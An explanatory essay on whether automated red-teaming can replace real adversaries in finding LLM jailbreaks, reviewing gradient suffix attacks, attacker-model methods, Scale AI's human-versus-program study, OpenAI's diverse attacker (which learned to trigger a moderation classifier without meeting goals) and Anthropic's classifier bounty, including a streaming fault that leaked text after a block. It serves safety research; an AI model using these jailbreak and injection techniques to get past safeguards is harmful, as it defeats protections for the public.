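# Can automated red-teaming replace real adversaries in finding jailbreaks?

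## What is being compared, and what replacement would mean

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to keep people from using them for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computers. They train the models to refuse some requests, and many also put filters around them. These measures are called misuse safeguards, and people get past them. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Developers test how well safeguards work by attacking them or inviting others to, which is called red-teaming.

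Programs now do part of that work. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that automated red-teaming helps it find and patch exploits in a web-browsing agent "before they're weaponized in the wild". Seven months later, in *GPT-Red* (2026), the company described human red-teaming as a bottleneck and automation as a kind of self-improvement for safety, in which today's models help make the next ones harder to attack.

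If machines can supply the attacks, a developer can build, break and repair a defence before anyone outside has used the model, and AI could do most of the work. If they can't, the developer will learn some of what it needs to know only after release, as hostile users appear and are detected, and more computing power won't speed that up much.

### The vocabulary, with cakes

Suppose a bakery sets up a chatbot and forbids it to reveal ten secret recipes. A customer who gets the lemon cake recipe by asking for a story about a baker has jailbroken the chatbot. If the same trick also gets the other nine recipes, with quantities and oven temperatures, the customer has found a universal jailbreak, which is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all of the forbidden questions in a domain.

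Universality matters most when the harm takes many steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Anthropic safeguards that have since become the main test case. Its argument starts from what a non-expert would need to make a weapon. Such a person can't check the answers, so the answers must be reliably correct. They must also go beyond general knowledge, and the jailbreak must work on nearly all of the many separate questions involved. A jailbreak that meets all these conditions in effect removes the model's safeguards. For a simpler misdeed, such as writing a fraudulent email, one answer may be enough.

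Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection lets a stranger turn the model against an innocent user. For example, the bakery's manager might ask an assistant to summarise customer reviews, one of which contains a hidden line telling the assistant to order four hundred eggs. Success at one kind of attack doesn't establish success at the other, and OpenAI's results with its trained attacker mostly concern prompt injection.

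The bakery might add a classifier safeguard, which is a separate model or a detector on the main model's internal activity that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Sharma and colleagues describe a version in which one classifier screens the user's input and another scores the reply as the main model produces it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once that estimate passes a threshold. The input classifier also blocks attempts to set up a code, because a filter that checks only the reply could miss an encoded recipe.

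To test all this, the bakery could keep a static test set of two hundred tricks that once worked on other chatbots and run through it after every update. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but a filter may pass because its makers trained it on similar tricks. An adaptive attack changes in response to the filter being tested. For example, a customer notices that the filter blocks questions about baking but not chemistry, and rephrases. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks by both programs and people as a loop: propose candidates, score them against the defence, select the best, update the approach and repeat. The two kinds of test can give very different results. One defence against prompt injection had a reported failure rate of 2% of scenarios on a static benchmark, but failed on 96% against an adaptive search.

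### Who does the attacking

Automated attackers range from programs that fill in templates to models trained only to attack. Some rely heavily on people. For instance, Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and had it write new attacks based on them.

Hired experts include a developer's own staff, contractors, outside scientists and government testers. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that such testers may work on versions customers never see, including early ones without safeguards, and that they bring knowledge the developer lacks, such as knowledge of regional politics or laboratory practice.

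Bounty hunters and contestants attack models for prizes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its classifiers. OpenAI (2026) pays $50,000 in a similar private program that covers biological misuse.

Last come the real adversaries, who attack a deployed system for their own ends and without the developer's consent.

Bounty hunters are not real adversaries, although they are outsiders who want money and Anthropic gives them a copy of the model with the same classifiers its customers face. Anthropic's participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement, receive free access and try to get answers to a set list of harmful biological questions, which the company grades on detail and accuracy. Few criminals would provide the name, affiliation and experience that OpenAI requests from applicants.

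The incentives differ too. A bounty pays for novelty and breadth, whereas a criminal can reuse an old trick that still works, and may want the answer to just one question that the organisers didn't think to list. Unlike a bounty hunter, who has permission, a criminal risks a closed account or prosecution, and so has reasons to hide, spread requests over many accounts, or give up and use another company's model. Anthropic also sends reports of ordinary technical flaws in its systems to a separate channel, but a criminal has no reason to keep those flaws separate from jailbreaks. Criminals also find out whether what they get works in practice, such as whether malware runs, while bounty hunters receive a grade.

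Bounties can still be a useful test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) both think bounties could help keep safeguards fit for purpose after release, much as reporting flaws helps ordinary software. Bounties for universal jailbreaks may well be harder than anything most criminals would attempt. But bounty hunters, like automated red-teaming programs, only stand in for real adversaries, so a program that beats every bounty hunter has not been shown to beat real adversaries.

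### What an adversary does for a defender

The most obvious job of red-teaming is finding weaknesses, and a single successful attack is enough to show that one exists. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". Ahmad and colleagues describe how testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that requests for innocent things that look like forbidden ones got past the defences against sexual images. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. The repair would have been just as useful if a program had found the weakness, so the concern about automation here is the weaknesses it misses.

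Measuring how strong a defence is requires a strong attacker, because a weak one makes any defence look good. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in testing can never prove it robust. A low success rate for an automated attacker is therefore informative only to the extent that we have independent reason to think the attacker is good, and that reason usually comes from comparing the attacker with humans.

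A defender also needs many examples of attacks to make repairs, because today's safeguards learn from them. Automation has its clearest advantage here. In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI argues that human exercises find valuable attacks but can't produce them in the number and variety that training requires. People and machines can also share the work. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the ones its human testers had written.

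The remaining role of real adversaries is to show what attackers want and do: which harms they pursue, how much trouble they will take, and which other tools they combine with the model. In the process Ahmad and colleagues describe, developers start a red-teaming campaign from hypotheses about who might do what to whom, and these are guesses, however well informed. Automated attackers also rely on such guesses. In each scenario OpenAI built to train its attacker, the threat model fixes in advance what the attacker controls and what counts as success. A program can become very good at reaching such a goal without providing any evidence that anyone has that goal.

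In its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release), AISI expects new methods of evasion to emerge during deployment and more people to try them, so it asks for a continuous signal of risk. The developer arranges both of AISI's examples, continuous evaluation and a jailbreak bounty. Whether arranged tests are enough, or misuse defences need contact with live attackers, is a separate dispute.

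Automated red-teaming could therefore replace real adversaries for some jobs but not others. A program might supply all the training examples a defender could use, but the defender would still know no more about who is attacking and why.

### Why the numbers don't convert

Even within a single job, researchers report results in units that can't be converted into one another. In the bakery example, suppose a program tries each of the ten recipes 90 times, making one attempt every six seconds, and each attempt has a 1% chance of working. A person spends five hours and 190 failed messages finding an approach, then uses it once on each recipe, and it works every time. These figures are invented, and the program's are averages.

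| | Program | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 9 of 900 (1%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Recipes obtained | about 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Time to first success | about 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| One method for all recipes | no | yes |

The program is thirty times faster, but the person is five times as likely to succeed on each attempt. The program is the better choice for someone who wants any one recipe, and the person is the better choice for someone who wants to open a rival bakery.

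The program's 60% comes from a formula that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses to make the same point. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392, though the attack itself hasn't improved. The formula assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to work. Adaptive attacks violate this assumption, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but not its size in practice.

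Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack had 392 tries at each forbidden request, while only one answer was counted for the second. They point out that an attack success rate is usually the share of goals reached, not the share of attempts that worked, and that studies often don't report the number of tries per goal.

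Nguyen and colleagues found that limiting the number of candidate answers can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against one small open model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that wraps the request in layered fiction succeeded on 32%. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five candidate answers, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fiction attack's rose to 66%. The exact figures deserve little weight because the researchers didn't repeat the runs, and the change also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one.

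The measured success rate also depends on what counts as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, translating requests into less common languages worked in 96% of cases. When another model graded the answers for how specific and convincing they were, the rate was 2.7%. On one of the target models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed were just the request translated back into English.

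A judge with good overall accuracy can also give misleading success rates. If the true success rate is α, the reported rate is on average the judge's hit rate times α plus its false-alarm rate times (1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The reported success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

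The time needed to find a first jailbreak at least measures effort. AISI's testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but AISI reports that the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. This time depends on the subject, however. According to the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, one model took about five hours to break on a narrow class of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. The time also depends on the testers' skill, and an hour of an expert's work has no obvious equivalent for a program that can run in a thousand copies. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) suggests a partial remedy for automated attacks, a success rate that discounts each success by the number of extra steps it took.

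Whether a jailbreak counts as universal depends on a threshold that someone has to choose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt that would get all five questions answered from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. A prompt that got only four answered would have missed the full prize, but it would have been enough for anyone who needed only those four answers.

These mismatches occur within single documents. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* reports two success rates for the same automated attacker. It succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, using instructions planted in third-party material, and in 0.05% of individual attacks against the later GPT-5.6 Sol, using direct prompt injections. The later model may well be far more robust, but the ratio of these two rates doesn't measure by how much.

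## 2022 to 2024: the first automated attackers and the lead people had over them

When researchers began attacking chatbots, they could draw on two older fields where different methods had worked best. In computer security, according to Nasr and colleagues, people find the best attacks. They use software to help, but the ideas are mostly human, except in fairly simple searches such as guessing passwords. Against image classifiers, programs that label pictures, simple algorithms that needed little computing power broke defences far more reliably than any person could. Researchers in that field tested new defences by writing and running code.

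Researchers at first treated language models like image classifiers. Both are neural networks, and a decade of work had shown that an attacker can almost always construct an input that makes a neural network produce a chosen wrong output. But from 2022 to 2024, defending chatbots turned out to be more like computer security, and skilled people got past defences that stopped automated attackers. The results below are from that period, and automated attackers have since become much stronger.

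### Why text was harder than pictures

An attack on an image classifier relies on the gradient, a calculation that shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would make the wrong answer more likely. The program adjusts all the pixels at once and repeats. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports that one to five gradient calculations can be enough.

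Text can't be adjusted by small amounts, because there is nothing halfway between "cake" and "lake". A gradient can only indicate which words might be worth swapping, and the program then has to test the swaps. It can't test every possible string, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens. People think of a story, a pretence or a gradual change of subject instead of searching token by token, and a gradient doesn't show how to improve a story.

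Someone attacking a commercial chatbot from outside can't calculate its gradient, because that requires the model's internal numbers and they see only its replies. The bakery's chatbot might give the same refusal to a request for the lemon cake recipe whether the request nearly worked or had no chance. A person can guess why the request failed, but an early program had little information to work with.

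The failure of the early programs was weak evidence that chatbots were robust, because existing attacks also failed on most test problems known to have solutions. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) reported that the better of two existing text attacks made Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to refuse, produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. To check whether the attacks were simply weak, the researchers built test problems with known solutions. They fed up to a million short strings to GPT-2, a small older model, and noted words that it produced only very rarely. They then used the attacks to try to make GPT-2 produce those words. The better attack solved 11% of the problems, and 31% when it had ten times as much text to work with.

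Carlini and colleagues also attacked open chatbots that accept pictures. They got toxic output every time by adjusting pixels instead of words, so the chatbots were vulnerable and the text attacks had been too weak to show it. They conjectured that a better text search would succeed, and one appeared the next month.

### How the early attackers worked

The earliest of these attackers simply wrote questions. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one of DeepMind's language models generated half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies, more than 18,000, as offensive. For comparison, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's human red-teaming, including failed attempts.

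This method needs a classifier to score replies, and it inherits that classifier's mistakes. It can also get stuck on one kind of question. Perez and colleagues used the scores to train the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The trained model drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well.

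When penalized more strongly for drifting from its original way of writing, the trained model produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries. So a program matched people at one task as early as 2022, but the task was easy because the harm was rudeness and the chatbot was guided mainly by a hand-written prompt. People also wrote a larger share of questions that were themselves offensive, 36% compared with at most 19% for the programs. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and programs were finding different failures, and that a developer should use both.

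Random variation at scale needs even less feedback. The program generates many versions of a request and checks which ones worked, but doesn't use the failures to guide later attempts. The first half million questions from Perez and colleagues come close to this. The method works well when successes are common. At a 3.7% success rate, about one try in 27 succeeds. In the GPT-2 experiment, blind search needed around a million tries to find one of the puzzle words. An attacker can make that many tries on their own computer, but on a commercial service the developer might notice.

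Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made gradient search work on text in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program adds a string of 20 tokens to a forbidden request, then changes the string to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. At each step, the program uses the gradient to find promising swaps, tries several hundred of them and keeps the best. It got Vicuna to attempt 99 of 100 harmful requests.

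Gradient search needs more access than the other methods because it only runs on a model whose internals the attacker holds. Zou and colleagues avoided this limit by building strings on open models and trying them on commercial ones. Of 388 requests, at least one string worked for 87% on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4 and only 2% on Claude 2. Longer searches didn't always help, because past a certain point the strings fitted the open models better and the commercial ones worse.

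One of the researchers then spent at most 30 seconds manually rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

Another weakness of the strings was that they looked like gibberish. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that blocks text a language model finds too improbable, and it caught nearly all of them. When they set the search to favour fluent text as well, it had difficulty producing strings that were both fluent and effective. The filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary requests, so no company could have used it alone to block users. But a person writing jailbreaks in plain English would have passed it easily. Jain and colleagues also estimated that the search took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier.

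Another approach used one language model to attack another. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), an attacker model proposes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score, and revises the prompt. The method needs no access to the target's internals, and its prompts are readable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes a version of this work, says the method needs less than 1/250 as many queries as gradient search.

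This attacker succeeded on half the requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 73% of those to Gemini, but it did poorly against Llama-2 and the Claude models. Chao and colleagues attribute this to those models' safety training. Plausibly, a model that refuses almost everything also gives the attacker little to learn from. They found that gradient search did no better against Llama-2, succeeding on 2% of requests. Zou and colleagues had reported 56% for single requests to the same family of models. The two studies used different sets of requests, so neither figure is strong evidence alone.

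### Scale AI's comparison of people and programs

The data company Scale AI published the clearest measurement of the human lead in August 2024. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four recent defences on 240 harmful requests from a standard test set. All four were applied to the same small open model, Llama 3 8B, without separate filters. Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, disrupt the model's internal activity when it turns harmful. LAT trains the model to withstand tampering with that activity, and DERTA trains it to break off and refuse partway through a harmful answer.

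At least six red-teamers worked on each defence, and the vast majority of them had tested three or more leading models before their release. For each request, one person had 30 minutes to get the answer through a chat interface. If they got only part of it, a second person started from scratch. If a reviewer rejected an apparent success, someone else tried again. GPT-4o then checked the successes the reviewers had approved.

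The researchers also tested three of the defences against six automated attacks, including gradient search and the method of Chao and colleagues. The figures are shares of the 240 requests.

| Defence | People | Best single program | Any of the six programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (its developers' tests) | not tested |

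Probably not all of this gap comes from people being better attackers. Each program had to succeed with a single message, whereas the people could hold a conversation, and 92% of their successes took more than one turn. An automated attack that works over several turns already existed, but its creators hadn't released the code. The people also got more than one attempt at some requests, and they cost orders of magnitude more. On the other hand, two of the programs could use the model's internals, which the people never saw, and the people's successes had to pass stricter checks. Li and colleagues say their results don't establish that human red-teaming is superior.

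The testers' comments suggest that adapting to each defence also mattered. RR made the model produce gibberish when certain words came up, so testers identified those words and avoided them. One tester found that LAT was almost immune to a trick they had relied on against CYGNET, and came up with another. The programs, by contrast, ran with the same default settings against every defence.

Automated scores also showed little of the difference between the defences RR and LAT. The six programs broke RR on 8% of requests and LAT on 10%, but people broke RR on 52% and LAT on 75%.

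Li and colleagues ran a separate test on a model that had gone through "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They used 43 questions about biology with possible weapons uses. Human testers recovered answers to 51% of the questions, and the six programs together recovered answers to 26%. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found half an hour too short, so the researchers lifted the time limit and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work. People with biosecurity training might have done better.

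### Attackers that repeat themselves

Success rates like these don't show another weakness of the early programs. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (November 2024) described automated attackers as tending either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. This matters most for repairs, because a defence trained on ten thousand versions of one trick may learn to stop only that trick.

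Attackers trained only to succeed tend to repeat the first trick that works, because trying others earns no extra reward. A model prompted to write attacks without this training produces plenty of variety, but almost all of its attacks fail. Other researchers had tried rewarding novelty too, but *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that the resulting variety can fade as training continues.

OpenAI's remedy was to split the job in two. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in full. First, a language model lists many goals, either by inventing them or by adapting old human attacks, and writes a test for each that a grader can apply to the reply. Then the researchers train an attacker that makes several attempts at each goal and can see its earlier attempts. From the second attempt on,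 its reward includes a novelty score, equal to 1 minus the new attack's similarity to the most similar earlier one.

An attacker could earn novelty points just by changing the subject, so the researchers first removed the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflects its goal, leaving roughly its style. They also penalised length, because the attacker had learned to pad its prompts with arbitrary text to make them look different. They multiplied the scores for success, novelty and brevity instead of adding them, so that a very high score on one couldn't make up for failing on another.

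They tested this on GPT-4 Turbo and scored the attacks for variety of style, where 0 means that all the attacks share one style. An attacker trained only for success succeeded in 96% of attempts but scored 0.05 for variety. An untrained attacker scored 0.67 for variety but succeeded in 1% of attempts. The full method struck a much better balance between success and variety than either, succeeding in 79% of attempts and scoring 0.48. With prompt injections, the untrained attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts and the full method in 35%.

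The 79%, however, counts any reply that OpenAI's moderation classifier judged unsafe, whether or not it met the attacker's assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues instead measured whether the reply met that goal, the success rate was about 3%. The attacker had mostly learned to trigger the classifier while ignoring the goal it was given. The prompt injection result doesn't have this problem, because its only measure of success was the test for the assigned goal.

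Variety was also hard to measure. Attacks from an earlier method that rewards novelty scored as fairly diverse, but they looked much the same to the researchers who read them.

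## February 2025: the bounty and public contest on Anthropic's classifiers

The defences that people beat in Scale AI's comparison changed the model itself. Anthropic instead put separate classifiers around the model and tested them with paid attackers, automated attacks and a contest open to anyone online. The automated attacks rarely worked. The public found a universal jailbreak in a week, whereas the paid attackers found none in two months.

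The tests differed in almost everything, including the system under attack, and machine-generated attacks had already helped to build the defence. This result is therefore not clearly another case of people outperforming programs.

### How Anthropic built the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues began with a set of written rules, which they call a constitution, listing the kinds of content the classifiers should block and the kinds they should allow. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Adding examples of harmless topics to the training data improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to distinguish harmful from harmless content more precisely.

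The researchers then used a language model to turn the rules into examples. The model, which had been trained to be helpful but had not been trained to refuse, wrote questions on each topic, followed by harmful and harmless answers. To add variety, the researchers translated the examples, paraphrased them, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless questions.

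Automated red-teaming used descriptions of known techniques to add longer attacks. An unrestricted model outlined a whole conversation in stages, then wrote out each stage. Attacks that worked went into a pool of examples for writing the next ones.

Many of these apparent successes didn't answer the forbidden question, much like the attacks from OpenAI's attacker that set off a moderation classifier without meeting their goal. Training on them made the classifiers worse, so the researchers kept an attack only if the answer it got overlapped enough with an unrestricted model's answer to the plain question. They also added a roughly equal number of harmless questions about the same dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and harmless questions generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

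The researchers used all this material to train two language models as the input and output classifiers. In early experiments, they had also trained the main model on successful attacks, but what it learned didn't reliably generalize, for instance from ordinary text to code.

People also helped shape the defence before the tests described below. Outside organisations and individuals attacked early versions, and Anthropic's own staff looked for new attacks on the prototypes.

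### Three tests of different systems

| | Private bounty | Automated evaluation | Public demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Classifiers | Prototype | Updated version | Exact version not published |
| Attackers | 405 people invited, 183 active | 10,000 synthetic prompts | 339 people who passed at least one question |
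| Effort | Over 3,000 hours (mean estimate 4,720) | One fixed list | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Ten questions on chemical weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Measure | Questions answered per report | Share of prompts that succeeded | Questions passed per person |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success cut from 86% to 4.4% | Four cleared all eight, one with a universal jailbreak |
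| Top prize | $15,000 | None | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | None | $55,000 |

The prototype in the private bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for a commercial product. For the automated evaluation, Sharma and colleagues trained new classifiers from a smaller model, with different rules and more examples. These refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the main model did by itself. They were stricter on some subjects than others, and wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very hard but harmless chemistry questions.

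The private bounty and the automated evaluation also had different standards for counting a question as answered. In both, graders compared each answer with a list of topics that an unrestricted model's answers tend to cover. If the unrestricted model typically covered eight of the listed topics, an answer had to cover four to count in the private bounty. Two were enough in the automated evaluation, but another model also had to confirm that the text really answered the question.

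### What the paid attackers did

Anthropic ran the private bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. Anthropic received 800 applications, used a Claude model to score nearly all of them for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people, from newcomers to university professors and full-time bounty hunters. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

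The researchers estimated participants' hours from usage logs because nobody had recorded them. They split the logs into short intervals and counted an interval as work if the participant sent at least one query in it. They chose the interval length that best fitted the hours that 69 participants reported. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the bottom of that range. Participants may have overstated their hours. Excluding traffic too fast for a person to have typed changed the mean by less than 150 hours, which suggests that participants did most of the work by hand, though some used other language models to help develop their attacks.

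Participants filed 113 reports, of which 85 counted. None got all ten questions answered at half the detail of an unrestricted model, though nine got more than six answered. At full detail, no report got more than five answered, and the best participant got six across all their reports. Only four reports got the hardest question answered at half detail, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

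Participants tried most of the jailbreak methods known at the time, including slow escalation over a conversation, role-play, encodings, text hidden in images, and splitting tasks into harmless-looking pieces. But the best-scoring reports relied mainly on rewording the question until it looked innocent and getting the model to write at great length. Sharma and colleagues argue that both methods worked largely by exploiting the grader. A long answer touches on more of the listed topics, whether or not anyone could use it. In one case, a reworded question about a toxin produced a general lecture on plant chemistry that earned five of twelve points.

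Participants were doing what the bounty paid them to do, but a criminal would have had no use for the lecture. However, the bounty paid for answers with only half the detail of a full answer, so participants had little reason to look for an attack that produced more. The bounty's results may therefore overstate how much harmful information participants obtained and understate how much they could have obtained.

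The researchers later resent a random tenth of the participants' queries to several versions of the system. The success rate was 0.5% with both classifiers running, 2% with only the input classifier, and 14% with only the model's own refusal training. Even the unrestricted model, which had no safeguards, gave a successful answer only 16% of the time, probably because participants had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that they were no longer asking for the dangerous information. If so, the classifiers hindered attackers even when they didn't block them, because attackers who disguised a question lost much of the answer.

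Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the target was a universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues defend their target with a simple model of a process in which every step must succeed. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their best participant got detailed answers to six questions in ten, and they generously assume half-detailed answers to the rest. The average chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, a novice with an unrestricted model succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95^50), and one facing the classifiers about 0.0002% of the time (0.77^50).

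The gap is very large because, in the model, any failed step ends the project. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real novices could recover from some errors by asking more questions, and they present the calculation only as an illustration. The calculation also leaves out attackers who need only a partial jailbreak, such as a trained chemist stuck on one step.

### A jailbreak that was really a software fault

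One report in the private bounty at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to the software around the classifiers, not the classifiers themselves. After the output classifier flagged a reply as harmful, that software could still send the participant up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words.

In the bakery example, the filter would correctly spot the lemon cake recipe at "cream the butter", but the printer connected to it would keep printing until the recipe reached the step where the cake goes in the oven.

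A test that only gives the classifier text and records whether the score crosses the threshold would miss this fault. Here the score correctly crossed the threshold, and the mistake happened afterward.

Sharma and colleagues' automated checks could easily have missed this failure. Their main evaluation judged complete replies. In a further check on 10,000 replies, they tested whether the output classifier would act early enough by cutting each reply it had blocked at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. Only 117 of the shortened replies were harmful. But this test assumes that the live system stops at that token, which the system in the bounty had failed to do.

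A program could also have found the fault if someone had run it against the complete system and scored it on the text that reached the user. But the fault shows the advantage of attackers who work from whatever appears on their screen, because they don't need the developer to guess in advance which part might break.

On the day the public demo opened, VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* described a bug in the demo's interface that let people, including the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model.

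### What the 4.4% left out

To make the automated test, Sharma and colleagues combined techniques from published jailbreaks and their own staff's attacks on prototypes with text transformations such as ciphers and translation. They applied the combinations to ten questions about chemical weapons and kept only the prompts that worked against an unrestricted model. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude when it was protected only by its refusal training, and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added.

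The paper reports the result for attacks held out from training, which is better evidence than a test on familiar attacks. It describes 5,681 attacks that used ingredients absent from the training variations, including some designed to beat classifiers. The researchers also trained this version without the attacks from their automated red-teaming, because in early experiments the harmless questions that came with those attacks were too close to the forbidden topics and muddied the training data.

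The figure should be discounted somewhat because the researchers chose the score thresholds for blocking that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms. New attacks would probably have gotten through slightly more often.

The larger problem is that 4.4% is an average over prompts, while someone looking for a universal jailbreak cares only about the best method. Anthropic counted 10,000 prompts, so about 440 worked. The average would be the same whether each method got answers to one or two questions or a few methods got answers to nearly all of them.

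Sharma and colleagues checked whether any single transformation answered all ten questions. None did, and they took that as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. Ten days after they announced the result, Anthropic confirmed that contestants had found a universal jailbreak in the public demo. This doesn't strictly refute them, because the demo had different questions and may have used a different version of the classifiers. But their check covered only the listed transformations, as written. It didn't test what happens when a person finds a method that works on three questions and spends the next two days adjusting it for the other five.

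The score came from a static test set, so it also could not have shown how long a break would take. Comparing the contestants with an adaptive program would have been fairer, but no automated attack of that kind succeeded against Anthropic's deployed classifiers until 2026.

### Seven days in public

The public demo opened on 3 February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. There was no prize until 5 February, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

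In all, 13,960 people had more than 800,000 chats and spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The smaller figures in the table cover only the 339 people who passed at least one question. Sharma and colleagues left out the rest to get a better idea of how the system fared against people with jailbreaking experience.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. The Decoder (2025) reported that on 9 February Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that one participant had passed every level but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. By the end of the contest, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova had found one. Anthropic judged another jailbreak, by Hunter Senft-Grupp, to be borderline universal, because he had to supply parts of the answer himself on the last question and rework the method for some others. The other two finishers used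 several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

The most successful strategies fell into four classes: ciphers and encodings, role-play, replacing suspicious words with innocent ones, and prompt injection. Participants in the private bounty had already used all four, and Anthropic had specifically trained the classifiers to block attempts to set up a code. The winners spent days finding versions that worked against this particular defence. The automated attackers of 2024 lacked that skill, but nothing about the four classes prevents a program from using them.

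The contest also depended on an automated grader, a Claude model instructed to compare each answer with one from an unrestricted model. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question, and participants usually ran it again. Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run, and it regraded the attempts of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. The number of finishers stayed at four, so grading errors probably made little difference to the result.

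The same errors could do more damage in automated red-teaming. A grader that refuses to evaluate dangerous text may record some of the best attacks as failures, and a program that learns from those grades would learn to avoid those attacks.

The contest's success rate is hard to compare with the 4.4%. The four finishers were 1.2% of the 339 people who passed a question, or 0.03% of everyone who tried, but neither percentage is a good measure of the defence. Nasr and colleagues explain that open contests attract many beginners and some people who repeatedly resubmit the same thing, so the average contestant is a poor guide to what a skilled one can do.

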